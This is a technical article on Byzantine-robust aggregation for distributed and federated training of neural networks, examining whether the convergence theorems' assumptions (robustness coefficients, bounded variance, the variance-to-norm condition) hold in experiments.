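# Do the assumptions behind Byzantine-robust aggregation hold for deep networks?

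## Robust aggregation and what its guarantees assume

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for training a machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send false results. The problem arises in data centres that split one training job across many machines, and in federated learning, where phones or institutions train a model together without sharing their data. The word "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. Computer scientists now use it for any component that may fail arbitrarily.

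A typical theorem about robust aggregation guarantees that training converges despite false results from some computers, as long as the honest computers' results do not differ too much and the loss function is smooth enough. Such a theorem can be correct but of little use to an engineer whose network does not meet these conditions.

### Training with a server and n workers

The standard procedure is distributed stochastic gradient descent. A server holds the model's parameters, a long vector θ, and in each round it sends θ to n workers. Each worker draws a random batch from its own data and computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It sends this vector gᵢ back. The server averages the n vectors and takes a small step the opposite way:

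θ ← θ − γ · (g₁ + … + gₙ)/n

Here γ is the learning rate. Because the batch is random, each gᵢ equals the worker's true gradient plus noise, so it is called a stochastic gradient.

Now suppose that f of the n workers are Byzantine. A software bug, a faulty chip or corrupted data can make a worker Byzantine without any malice, but the proofs allow for the worst case. In the threat model of *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021), the Byzantine workers know everything the honest workers compute and may send any vector. However, they must make up less than half of all workers, and the same workers must stay Byzantine from the first round to the last. Karimireddy and colleagues show that no method could converge if a different set could turn Byzantine in each round. The server is trustworthy but does not know which workers are Byzantine.

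A single Byzantine worker can make a plain average equal any vector v. If worker n is Byzantine, it sends n·v − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁). Weighting the workers differently does not help, because a worker with nonzero weight w can subtract the others' weighted sum from v and divide the result by w. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no update rule based on a linear combination of the workers' vectors tolerates even one Byzantine worker.

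### Rules that replace the average

The server therefore needs a different function of the n vectors x₁, …, xₙ, an aggregation rule. Six come up repeatedly.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the n values separately in each coordinate.
- The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the n − 2f that remain.
- The geometric median is the point v that minimises the summed distance Σ‖v − xᵢ‖.
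- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, returns the one received vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours. The variant that Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, analyse counts the n − f nearest, the vector itself included; the original counts one fewer.
- Minimum-diameter averaging looks for the n − f vectors whose largest pairwise distance is smallest, and averages those.
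- Centred clipping starts from a guess v, usually the previous round's output, and returns v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v)·min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖), so that no worker can pull the guess by more than τ/n.

The aggregation rules also differ in how much computation they need. Minimum-diameter averaging compares subsets of workers, and with 25 workers, 11 of them Byzantine, there are about 4.5 million subsets in every round. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) ran it only where the computation was manageable.

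Suppose five workers, one of them Byzantine, train a model with two parameters. The honest workers send the gradients (2, 2), (0, 3), (1, 4) and (5, 3), whose mean is (2, 3). The Byzantine worker sends (−18, −27). The plain average of all five gradients is then (−2, −3), the reverse of the honest mean, so the server updates the parameters in a direction that increases the loss.

The trimmed mean sorts the first coordinates as −18, 0, 1, 2, 5, drops the lowest and highest, and averages the rest to get 1. In the second coordinate it keeps 2, 3 and 3, so its output is (1, 2.67), which differs from the honest mean but points in roughly the same direction. For each vector, Krum adds up the squared distances to the three nearest others, which gives 20 for (2, 2), 24 for (1, 4), 32 for (0, 3), 52 for (5, 3) and 3,787 for the false vector. It returns (2, 2), which has the smallest sum. Both outputs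 would stay the same if the Byzantine worker made its vector a million times longer.

Suppose the honest workers in this example disagree more. Their mean stays at (2, 3), but every deviation from it is ten times as large, so they send (2, −7), (−18, 3), (−8, 13) and (32, 3). The Byzantine worker still sends (−18, −27). The trimmed mean now gives (−8, −0.33) and Krum gives (−18, 3). A step against either vector raises the honest loss. The only change from the earlier example is that the honest workers' spread is larger relative to their mean gradient.

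### The coefficient that belongs to the rule

Allouah and colleagues put this into a definition that much of the later theory uses. An aggregation rule A is (f, κ)-robust if, for any vectors x₁, …, xₙ and every subset S of n − f of them,

‖A(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) · Σ_{i∈S} ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖²

where x̄_S is the mean of the vectors in S. In words, the squared error is at most κ times the honest workers' variance. The inequality has to hold for every subset because the server cannot tell which one is honest. It mentions no probability distribution, no loss function and no network. In the first example above the honest variance is 4 and the squared errors are 1.11 for the trimmed mean and 1 for Krum, well inside what the proofs allow for those rules (10.7 and 32).

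The trimmed mean's guarantee can be proved for arbitrary inputs by matching false values with honest ones. The rule drops f values at each end, and there are only f false values in total, so if a false value survives, the rule must have dropped honest values at least as extreme on both sides. Each surviving false value can then be paired with a different discarded honest value that lies at least as far from the honest mean. The spread of the honest values therefore limits the damage, whatever the attacker sends.

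κ cannot be zero, however. Suppose that five workers send the numbers 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. Perhaps the four zeros are honest; their variance is nil, so the rule must return exactly 0. But perhaps the 1 is honest and one of the zeros is false. Then the honest mean is 1/4, the squared error is 1/16 and the honest variance 3/16, which forces κ to be at least 1/3. The general limit is r = f/(n − 2f). The table sets the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues prove against this limit, worked out for 17 workers.

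| Rule | Proven κ | f = 1 | f = 4 | f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 4.55 | 8.35 | 324 |
| Krum (variant) | 6(1 + r) | 6.40 | 8.67 | 54 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.43 | 3.85 | 432 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.07 | 0.44 | 8 |

These numbers are loose upper bounds from proofs. With f = 8, the trimmed mean discards sixteen of seventeen values and is therefore the same function as the median, yet one proof gives 432 and the other 324. A smaller proven κ also doesn't always mean better training. Allouah and colleagues propose averaging each vector's n − f nearest neighbours before applying the rule, and prove that the resulting coefficient is at most 8f/(n − f)·(κ + 1). For Krum with four Byzantine workers out of 17, this bound is 23.8, which is larger than the bound for Krum alone. But in their experiment with the same numbers of workers,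 on the MNIST handwritten digits with very unevenly distributed data, the extra step raised Krum's worst accuracy over five attacks from 10% to 70%.

Two of the six rules do not fit the table. For minimum-diameter averaging, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove a slightly different bound, also valid for any input, in which the error is at most 2f/(n − f) times the largest distance between two honest vectors. Centred clipping is the larger exception, because its coefficient does not depend only on the rule. The guarantee of Karimireddy and colleagues covers at most 10% Byzantine workers, with a constant of 4,000 that they did not try to optimise. In their theory, the clipping length τ depends on the variance of the honest vectors. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the rule therefore needs advance knowledge of the gradient noise, as well as a first guess of known accuracy.

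### A convergence theorem taken apart

κ says how far one round can go wrong, as a multiple of the honest spread. A convergence theorem also has to say how large that spread is and what many slightly wrong rounds add up to. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, give a general version. Write Fᵢ for the expected loss of worker i on its own data, F for the average of these losses over the h = n − f honest workers, and ∇ for the gradient. Three further assumptions describe the learning problem.

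The first limits the noise. A stochastic gradient must be right on average, and its variance must stay below a constant:

E‖gᵢ − ∇Fᵢ(θ)‖² ≤ σ²

The second limits heterogeneity, the differences between honest workers that would remain even if each of them used all its data:

(1/h) · Σ ‖∇Fᵢ(θ) − ∇F(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖∇F(θ)‖²

G covers disagreement that persists where the overall gradient is zero, because different workers' losses have their minima in different places. B covers disagreement that grows in proportion to the overall gradient. The third assumption is smoothness, which says that the gradient changes at a limited rate as the parameters move:

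‖∇F(θ) − ∇F(θ′)‖ ≤ L·‖θ − θ′‖

The proof first bounds the spread of the vectors that honest workers send. This spread comes from noise and heterogeneity, and is on average at most σ² + G² + B²‖∇F‖². The aggregation rule then keeps the expected squared error of the server's update, measured from the honest mean, to at most κ(σ² + G² + B²‖∇F‖²). Smoothness implies that, in a round with a small step, the loss falls on average by at least about (γ/2)(‖∇F‖² − squared error), less some terms of order γ²L.

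So the proof can guarantee progress only while the squared gradient exceeds the squared error. Setting the two equal and solving for ‖∇F‖² gives the level at which the guarantee runs out:

κ(σ² + G²) / (1 − κB²)

This is the error floor in the theorem. Ruan and colleagues prove that the expected squared gradient length, averaged over T rounds, is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√T plus a constant multiple of this floor. The multiple approaches one as the steps get smaller. More rounds shrink only the first term. The learning rate must stay below a fraction of 1/L, so L affects how many rounds it takes to shrink the first term, but it does not appear in the floor. The proof still needs some finite L to move from a claim about vectors to one about the loss, and for some deep networks' losses, a single L is hard to justify.

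Unlike the others, B is in the denominator, and the theorem requires κB² to stay below a limit just under 1. With four Byzantine workers out of 17 and the proven coefficients, B² must be below about 0.26 for the trimmed mean and 0.12 for Krum. The theorem gives no guarantee above these limits, and a large B also lowers the share of Byzantine workers that any method can withstand. If each worker sends a running average of its past gradients, known as worker momentum, σ² moves from the floor to the shrinking term, but the heterogeneity part stays in the floor.

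No proof can remove the floor for all robust rules. Ruan and colleagues construct a learning problem, and a rule that only just satisfies the robustness inequality, for which training ends with an error of this order. They designed that rule to be as harmful as its κ permits, so a particular rule could still do better on a particular problem.

An earlier theorem by Allouah and colleagues shows the same structure with less in the way. There every honest worker computes its exact gradient, so σ² is zero, and B is zero too. After T rounds the method returns parameters with

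‖∇F‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(F(θ₀) − F*)/T

where θ₀ is the starting point and F* the lowest value of the loss. If all workers hold the same data, G is zero, and any rule with a finite κ eventually gets as close to a zero gradient as one likes. A poor rule with κ = 324 then has a perfect guarantee. Conversely the best coefficient in the table, 0.43, guarantees next to nothing when G is large.

### What the designer can prove, and what the problem decides

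The floor is thus a product of two quantities, only one of which can be derived before training. A designer can establish κ on paper from the rule and the two numbers n and f, before anyone has collected data. Farhadkhani and colleagues emphasize that their own closely related criterion can also be verified offline, regardless of how training goes or how the gradients are distributed. σ², G, B and L can't be derived this way, because they depend on the data and how it is divided among workers, on the architecture, and on the trajectory, the sequence of parameter values that the run visits. The theorem requires constants that hold at *every* θ. Its proof uses the first two assumptions only at the points that training reaches, and smoothness only between consecutive points, but nobody knows those points in advance.

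The designer has some influence on the second group. Larger batches reduce σ², and a party that controls all the data can shuffle it before distributing it to the workers, which reduces G and B. In a one-dimensional test problem, Ruan and colleagues wrote the workers' loss functions themselves, so they could set G and B exactly. The final error rose with B² and with κ, as the theorem predicts. For a small network on MNIST, they could adjust only the batch size and a parameter for how unevenly the digits were divided among the 17 workers. Adjusting these changes the noise or the heterogeneity, but knowing the settings is not enough to know σ² or G.

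The number f is an assumption about the participants, so it belongs to neither group. The trimmed mean and Krum both take it as an input, and every entry in the table depends on it. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that one attacker might pose as many workers, and suggest that participants register beforehand. Whether the assumed f is correct is an administrative question that measuring gradients cannot settle.

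### An approximate stationary point

If all the assumptions hold with known constants, the theorem guarantees a small gradient of F, meaning an approximate stationary point of the honest workers' average loss. In a deep network, this point may be a good minimum, a poor one, a plateau, or a saddle point, where the loss is flat to first order but still falls in some direction. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm could in theory get stuck at a saddle point. The guarantee is limited in this way because finding the global minimum of a non-convex loss is computationally intractable in general. Theorems about ordinary training without Byzantine workers usually have the same limitation.

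Even this guarantee may be vacuous if the floor is high. For the trimmed mean with four Byzantine workers out of 17, no heterogeneity and no momentum, the floor is 3.85σ², which corresponds to a gradient norm of about 2σ. If the gradient norm is already below that at the start of training, a server that never updated the model would satisfy the bound. Some older theorems, including the one for Krum, explicitly require σ to be small relative to the norm of the true gradient.

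Ruan and colleagues also treat losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇F‖² ≥ 2μ(F − F*) for some μ > 0, under which a small gradient implies a loss near the lowest possible value. The floor on the loss is then of order κ(σ² + G²)/(μ(1 − κB²)). But μ is another constant that depends on the problem, and the condition excludes saddle points and poor local minima by assumption. Even when the condition holds, the result covers only the loss on the honest workers' data, not accuracy on new data or backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model that otherwise works well. Karimireddy and colleagues set backdoors aside as orthogonal to the attacks they study.

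## The variance-to-norm condition and how often it is met

Recent theorems have an error floor of κσ² when all honest workers draw from the same data. The first theorems about robust aggregation had no such floor, and instead assumed that the noise is small compared with the gradient wherever the gradient is not zero. This assumption is the variance-to-norm condition. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, who helped prove the original theorem for Krum, later helped measure the condition on neural networks and found that for Krum it almost never held.

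### Resilience as an angle

Blanchard and colleagues introduced the property that these theorems establish, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, restate it as follows. At least n − f of the n vectors are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean g is the true gradient, and the others may be anything. An aggregation rule with output R is (α, f)-resilient, for some angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if

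⟨E[R], g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α)·‖g‖² > 0

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. In addition, the second, third and fourth moments of ‖R‖ must stay below linear combinations of products of the honest gradients' moments.

The inequality holds whenever the average output E[R] lies in a ball around g with radius sin α·‖g‖. Every vector in this ball is within an angle α of g, so the average output has a positive component along the true gradient, and a small enough step against the output lowers the loss on average. The requirement on moments excludes rules whose output is right on average but occasionally enormous. Because all honest vectors must come from one distribution, the definition does not cover workers whose data follow different distributions.

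Nobody can check this property directly, since it must hold for every vector that Byzantine workers might send. Researchers therefore prove it from a condition on the honest gradients alone:

σ/‖g‖ < 1/k(n, f)

The left side is the variance-to-norm ratio, which despite its name divides a standard deviation by a length. At a ratio of 2, the noise in a single worker's gradient is typically twice as long as the gradient itself. The threshold constant k(n, f) depends on the rule, the total number of workers n and the number of Byzantine workers f. The condition is sufficient for resilience but not necessary. Still, in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021) called it the only existing technique for testing in theory whether a rule is resilient.

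For the coordinate-wise median, the constant is k² = n − f. Honest workers are in the majority, so in each coordinate the median lies between the smallest and largest honest values. Its squared error is at most the largest squared deviation of any honest value from g in that coordinate, which is at most the sum of all n − f squared deviations. Summing over coordinates and taking the expectation gives E‖R − g‖² ≤ (n − f)σ². The average output therefore lies within √(n − f)·σ of g, so if √(n − f)·σ < ‖g‖, it has a positive inner product with g.

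### What the thresholds require

In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience*, Guerraoui and colleagues list these constants:

- Krum: k² = 2·[n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1))/(n − 2f − 2)]
- Coordinate-wise median: k² = n − f
- Minimum-diameter averaging: k = √8·f/(n − f)

With 18 workers, five of them Byzantine, the fraction for Krum is (5·11 + 25·12)/6, or about 59.2. This gives k² ≈ 2·(13 + 59.2) ≈ 144.3 and k ≈ 12.0, so the ratio must be below 0.083. The true gradient must therefore be at least twelve times as long as the noise in one worker's estimate. The ratio must be below 1/√13, or about 0.28, for the median and below 0.92 for minimum-diameter averaging.

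A worker can reduce its noise by averaging over more examples, but σ falls only as one over the square root of the batch size. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is 2 with batches of 32. To meet Krum's threshold, the noise must fall by a factor of 24, which requires a batch about 577 times larger, or roughly 18,500 examples per worker. The median would need about 1,660 examples per worker, and minimum-diameter averaging about 150. With Krum, the 18 workers would process about 330,000 examples per step in total, more than five times the whole MNIST training set.

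The condition is this strict partly because the proofs are loose. More honest workers should make the median more reliable, yet if n rises from 18 to 100 while f stays at five, its threshold drops from 0.28 to 0.10. This happens because the argument above replaces the largest honest deviation with the sum of all of them, which grows with every worker. The coefficient κ of Allouah and colleagues gives a better bound here on how far the average output can lie from g, so 1/√κ can replace 1/k in the angle inequality. The median's threshold then becomes 0.31 with 18 workers and 0.47 with 100. For their variant of Krum with 18 workers, the threshold is 0.32, nearly four times that of the original Krum, and the batch size needed in the example falls from 18,500 to about 1,250. Better constants make the condition easier to meet, but the noise must still stay below a fixed fraction of the gradient.

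### Why the condition fails near a stationary point

The ratio divides by the length of g, which is supposed to be zero at the end of training. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and two training examples, with losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)². The average loss is lowest at θ = 0, and its gradient is θ. A worker that draws one example at random computes either θ − 1 or θ + 1, so the noise has standard deviation 1 everywhere and the ratio is 1/|θ|.

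With five Byzantine workers out of 18, Krum's condition therefore fails at every point less than 12 from the minimum, and the median's condition fails at every point less than 3.6 from it. If each worker averages 100 independent draws, these distances shrink to 1.2 and 0.36, and larger batches shrink them further but never to zero.

The condition also fails near a stationary point of any smooth loss whose noise does not vanish there. If σ is at least some positive σ₀ around the stationary point, then at distance ρ the gradient's norm is at most Lρ, by smoothness, and the ratio is at least σ₀/(Lρ). The condition therefore fails everywhere within a distance of k·σ₀/L. The exception is a model that fits its training data so well that every example's gradient is zero at the same point, because the noise then vanishes together with the gradient. This cannot happen in the two-example problem, because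 the examples pull θ in opposite directions.

Guerraoui and colleagues define a weaker, η-approximated condition, which requires the inequality only where the gradient norm exceeds some number η. In their convergence proof, either the gradient norm is at most η in some round, or the original condition holds in every round and the older theorem applies. They conclude that the smallest expected squared gradient norm over T rounds is at most the larger of η² and a term that shrinks like (log T)/√T.

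If σ is bounded, any η above k·σ is sufficient, so the guarantee holds only down to about k²σ². This limit has the same form as the floor κσ² and can be equally uninformative. In the two-example problem with Krum, η is about 12, so a run that starts at θ = 10 satisfies the guarantee before its first step.

### Measurements on small image networks

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis (2019), in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers*, built a training system that tolerates both Byzantine servers and Byzantine workers. Its guarantee depends on the condition for minimum-diameter averaging. To test whether that condition held, they estimated the variance-to-norm ratio over the first 100 training steps for batch sizes up to 256, and compared the average with the thresholds for one and for five Byzantine workers. They did the same for Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages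 several of the best-scoring vectors.

Multi-Krum did not meet its threshold at any batch size. Minimum-diameter averaging met its threshold with one Byzantine worker at batch sizes such as 32 and 128, but with five Byzantine workers it did not meet it even at a batch size of 256.

The design limits what these results can establish. The first 100 steps probably favour the condition, since gradients are usually large early in training. The paper does not name the network or dataset behind the measurement, and it restricts its claim about Multi-Krum to its "academic model and dataset"; the rest of its evaluation used MNIST and the CIFAR-10 collection of small colour photographs. It also used k = 2f/(n − f) for minimum-diameter averaging, which is smaller than the later constant by a factor of √2. With 18 workers, the smaller constant raises the threshold from 0.92 to 1.3 for five Byzantine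 workers, and from 6.0 to 8.5 for one. The condition fails with five under either constant, but whether it holds with one is less certain at small batches.

With 18 or more workers, that failure implies an average ratio above 1.3 at a batch size of 256, which corresponds to about 3.7 at a batch size of 32. The ratio of 2 in the illustration above was therefore optimistic.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also ran "A Little Is Enough", an attack published by Baruch and colleagues in 2019. Each Byzantine worker estimates the honest mean and shifts it in every coordinate by a small multiple of the honest standard deviation, which makes the false vector hard to tell from an honest one. With eight Byzantine workers out of 20, accuracy fell from 67% without an attack to around 40%. El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the drop to the unmet condition, but their experiment cannot isolate that cause because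 adding Byzantine workers both lowers the threshold and strengthens the attack.

A few months later, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2020) published a larger study, *Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Learning*, which recorded the ratio throughout training runs of 3,000 steps. They trained a fully connected network with 79,510 parameters on MNIST, using 51 workers and batches of 83, and a convolutional network with about 1.3 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using 25 workers and batches of 50. The Byzantine workers used either "A Little Is Enough" or "Fall of Empires", an attack by Xie and colleagues in which Byzantine workers send a multiple of the honest mean. The multiple in this study was −0.1.

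The server used Krum, the median or Bulyan, a rule that applies Krum repeatedly and then takes a trimmed average around the median. Roughly a quarter or roughly half of the workers were Byzantine, but Bulyan can run only with a quarter, so there were five combinations of rule and f. Each was tested with two networks, two attacks, two learning rates and two ways of computing momentum, for a total of 80 settings under attack. Each setting was run with five random seeds, giving 400 runs. Eight further settings used plain averaging without an attack.

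The table shows how small the ratio had to be in these settings. The last column uses κ for the Krum variant that Allouah and colleagues analyse, in place of Krum's original constant.

| Dataset | n | f | Krum and Bulyan | Median | Krum variant, using κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 51 | 12 | 0.043 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| MNIST | 51 | 24 | 0.0057 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 5 | 0.089 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
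| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 11 | 0.017 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

In 394 of the 400 runs, Krum's condition did not hold at any step. In the other six, all on CIFAR-10, it held for at most four of the 3,000 steps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the count once as a test of Krum's condition and once as a test of Krum's or the median's, so it is most reliable for Krum and Bulyan, which share a threshold.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that the squared ratio was often 10 to 100 times too high, which means σ/‖g‖ was about three to ten times too high. Meeting the condition through batch size alone would have required each worker to use 10 to 100 times as many examples per step.

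The strict old constants could explain only some of the failures. For Krum with 24 Byzantine workers out of 51, the threshold of 0.0057 is so low that almost any noise would exceed it. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues also report that the variance was often at least ten times too large for all three rules, including the median. Wherever that was true, σ/‖g‖ was at least 0.5 in every setting in the table. The condition would still fail in those cases under the newer constants, which even in their most lenient settings require σ/‖g‖ to be below 0.35 for the Krum variant and below 0.38 for the median.

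Half of the 400 runs already used worker momentum, the proposed method for lowering the ratio, and in those runs the ratio was measured on the momentum vectors. In all 400 runs, an attacker influenced the training trajectory. This is the right test for a theorem about training under attack, but the count provides little evidence of how often the condition holds in ordinary training.

Accuracy varied widely among runs that violated the condition. Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, Krum with momentum at the server reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST but only about 20% on CIFAR-10. The "Fall of Empires" attack had almost no effect when about a quarter of the workers were Byzantine. The theorem assumes the condition holds, so it can't be used to predict the results of any of these runs.

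*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), by the same three authors, expands this work to 736 configurations and six defences, again with five seeds each, for a total of 3,680 runs. The count of 394 in 400 comes from the smaller 2020 set and is not a rate for all 3,680, but the 2021 abstract does describe the need for a low ratio as the main weakness of existing defences.

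Both sets of measurements are more than six years old and come from small image classifiers. The ratio depends on the architecture, the batch size and the stage of training, so these numbers may not hold for a large language model trained with far larger batches. They do show that the condition failed in the kind of experiment researchers then used to test robust rules. El-Mhamdi and colleagues chose settings very close to those in the papers that introduced the two attacks, and infer that the condition had probably failed in those papers' experiments too. Baruch and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion about their own experiments in a different way.

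### Noise added for privacy

In federated learning, workers often have a reason to add noise to their gradients. Gradients can reveal training data, and a server that follows the protocol may still try to extract it. The standard protection is differential privacy. A procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if changing one training example can raise the probability of any set of outputs from p to at most e^ε p + δ. To achieve this, each honest worker clips every example's gradient to a maximum length C, averages the clipped gradients, and adds independent Gaussian noise with variance s² to each of the average's d coordinates before sending it.

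In *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience*, Guerraoui and colleagues prove that with any such noise, no aggregation rule satisfies the variance-to-norm condition at every point. Their proof uses the argument about stationary points, with a guaranteed minimum of noise. The added noise contributes d·s² to the variance regardless of the data, so σ is at least √d·s everywhere, even in a network that fits every example perfectly. At a point with a nonzero gradient within k·√d·s/L of a stationary point, smoothness implies that the gradient's norm is at most k·√d·s. This is at most k·σ, so the condition fails there.

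Since k can be any positive number, the result covers every rule with a threshold constant, existing or future. It assumes only that the loss is smooth, has a stationary point and is not flat everywhere. It removes the condition on which the existing proofs of robustness relied, but it does not prove that private training cannot be robust.

With typical settings, the problem also occurs far from stationary points. In one configuration Guerraoui and colleagues tested, ε is 0.2, δ is 10⁻⁵, C is 2 and the network has 79,510 parameters. For batches of 50 from the 60,000 MNIST training images, their formula gives s ≈ 0.044 per coordinate, so the full noise vector has a length of about 12. Clipping limits the length of the true gradient to 2, so before any momentum the ratio is at least 6 at every point. With three Byzantine workers out of 15, even minimum-diameter averaging requires a ratio below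 1.41.

A batch size of 1,500 lowers this minimum to about 0.66. Minimum-diameter averaging could then meet its condition while gradient norms are large. The median and Krum still could not meet theirs at any point, because their thresholds are 0.29 and 0.13.

Larger batches reduce privacy noise faster than sampling noise. One example can change the average of b clipped gradients by at most 2C/b, so for a fixed privacy level in each step, the simplest version of the method adds noise whose length is proportional to √d/b. Sampling noise falls only as 1/√b. However, privacy noise also grows with the number of parameters, d. In *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, Guerraoui and colleagues show that to keep the resilience guarantee, either the batch must grow in proportion to √d or the tolerated fraction of Byzantine workers must shrink in proportion to 1/√d. To tolerate the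 same fraction, a network with a hundred times as many parameters would need batches ten times as large. They judge combining privacy and resilience in this way impractical for large models.

Their later experiments, which trained the same small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 15 workers, were somewhat more encouraging. Without attackers or privacy noise, the network reached 84–85% accuracy. With six Byzantine workers using "A Little Is Enough" and the strictest privacy setting, ε = 0.05, accuracy stayed well below 60% even with batches of 1,500. In other demanding settings, larger batches recovered most of the lost accuracy. Each worker needed at least 1,000 examples per step to match the accuracy that private training without attackers reached with batches of about 50. Guerraoui and colleagues also saw reasonable accuracy in runs that violated even the η-approximated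 condition. They left open whether the condition is stricter than necessary or the attacks were weaker than the worst case.

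## The size of gradient noise: bounded variance, momentum and parameter count

The variance-to-norm condition rarely held, so later theorists such as Karimireddy and colleagues assumed only that honest stochastic gradients equal the true gradient on average and that their variance stays below a fixed number σ². The convergence theorem above also uses this bounded-variance assumption.

The bounded variance assumption does not involve the length of the gradient, so it can hold even at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. In the two-example problem above, it holds with σ = 1 at every point, including those near θ = 0, where the ratio grows without limit. It is also weaker than the assumptions in several other theories. Farhadkhani and colleagues list results that require the noise to have sub-Gaussian tails or a fixed maximum length, and even Gaussian noise has no maximum length.

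In general, neither assumption implies the other. If the noise grows in proportion to the gradient, the noise-to-gradient ratio can stay low everywhere even though no finite σ bounds the noise at every θ. But if the gradient's length never exceeds some limit M during a run, a ratio below 1/k keeps the noise below M/k, so bounded variance, the newer assumption, is the weaker one for that run.

σ is still unknown before training, because it has to bound the noise at every point the run will visit, and heavy-tailed noise may have no finite σ. Clipping gradients guarantees a finite σ, but the resulting bound may be useless. El-Mhamdi and colleagues clipped each worker's gradient to length 2 on MNIST, which guarantees σ ≤ 2. For the trimmed mean with 12 Byzantine workers out of 51, as in their experiment, κ is 3.85. The floor κσ² on the squared gradient length then permits a gradient of length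 3.9, which is longer than any clipped gradient can be. Clipping also violates the other half of the assumption, that the stochastic gradients average to the true gradient.

### The error of rules without memory

The floor κσ² might be an artefact of loose proofs. Karimireddy and colleagues show that for a large class of methods it is not. Their lower bound applies to any algorithm whose output stays the same if the workers' vectors are reshuffled within each round. Write δ = f/n for the Byzantine fraction, and suppose that the loss is strongly convex with constant μ, meaning that it curves upwards at least as steeply as ½μ‖θ‖². For every such algorithm there is a problem of this kind on which the expected loss stays above its minimum by at least a constant times

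δσ²/μ

however long training lasts. Strongly convex problems are the easiest ones in optimisation, so the difficulty does not come from saddle points or poor minima.

The reason is that Byzantine workers can hide small biases in the noise of honest gradients, and these biases add up over many rounds. Suppose the true gradient is μθ and Byzantine workers shift the server's update by a constant b. Training then settles where μθ + b = 0, at a distance b/μ from the minimum, and the excess loss is b²/(2μ). The same bias moves the parameters further when the loss is flatter, with a smaller μ. The largest bias that a fraction δ of the workers can hide is about √δ·σ, so the excess loss is of order δσ²/μ, as in the theorem.

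A thought experiment shows where √δ·σ comes from. In it, 1,000 workers train a model with one parameter, θ. In the first case, all workers are honest, and each sends θ − 10 with probability 0.1 and θ otherwise. The average gradient is θ − 1, so the minimum is at θ = 1. In the second case, 900 honest workers always send θ, so the minimum is at θ = 0, but 100 Byzantine workers send θ − 10. In both cases, about 900 copies of θ and 100 copies of θ − 10 arrive in each round. An algorithm that uses only these values has to give the same answer in both cases, and that answer is at least 0.5 away from one of the two minima. The noise in the first case has standard deviation σ = 3, and the Byzantine fraction in the second is δ = 0.1, so √δ·σ is about 0.95, close to the gap of 1 between the minima.

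The two populations do differ in which workers send the low values. In the attacked population, the same 100 workers send them every round, while in the all-honest one the set changes from round to round. Only a method that tracks individual workers can use this difference, and only if the Byzantine workers keep their identities, as the threat model assumes.

The lower bound applies to the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median because their outputs don't depend on which worker sent which vector. It also applies when momentum is computed at the server, as is usual. Server momentum is a running average of past aggregated vectors, so it depends on earlier rounds, but reshuffling the workers would not change it.

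The theorem applies only if there are at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine workers after t rounds, which means 37 for 3,000 rounds. The experiments of El-Mhamdi and colleagues had at most 24, so the bound does not formally apply to runs of that size. The evidence for such runs is empirical. Karimireddy and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, and without worker momentum every robust rule they tried lost considerable accuracy, including their own centred clipping.

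### Averaging each worker's gradients over time

Worker momentum is the simplest way to track individuals. Each honest worker i keeps a running average and sends that in place of its latest gradient:

mᵢ,ₜ = β·mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·gᵢ,ₜ

The momentum coefficient β lies between 0 and 1. Unrolling the recursion shows that the gradient from j rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βʲ. If the noise is independent between rounds and has variance σ² each time, the variances add with squared weights:

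(1 − β)²·σ²·(1 + β² + β⁴ + …) = σ²·(1 − β)²/(1 − β²) = σ²·(1 − β)/(1 + β)

Momentum reduces the variance to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original value, which is 1/19 for β = 0.9 and 1/199 for β = 0.99. A worker would otherwise need batches 19 or 199 times as large to get the same reduction, whereas momentum achieves it without computing extra gradients. A persistent bias does not shrink, because averaging a constant leaves it unchanged. As the variance falls, the honest vectors move closer together, so a false vector must be closer to them to avoid detection.

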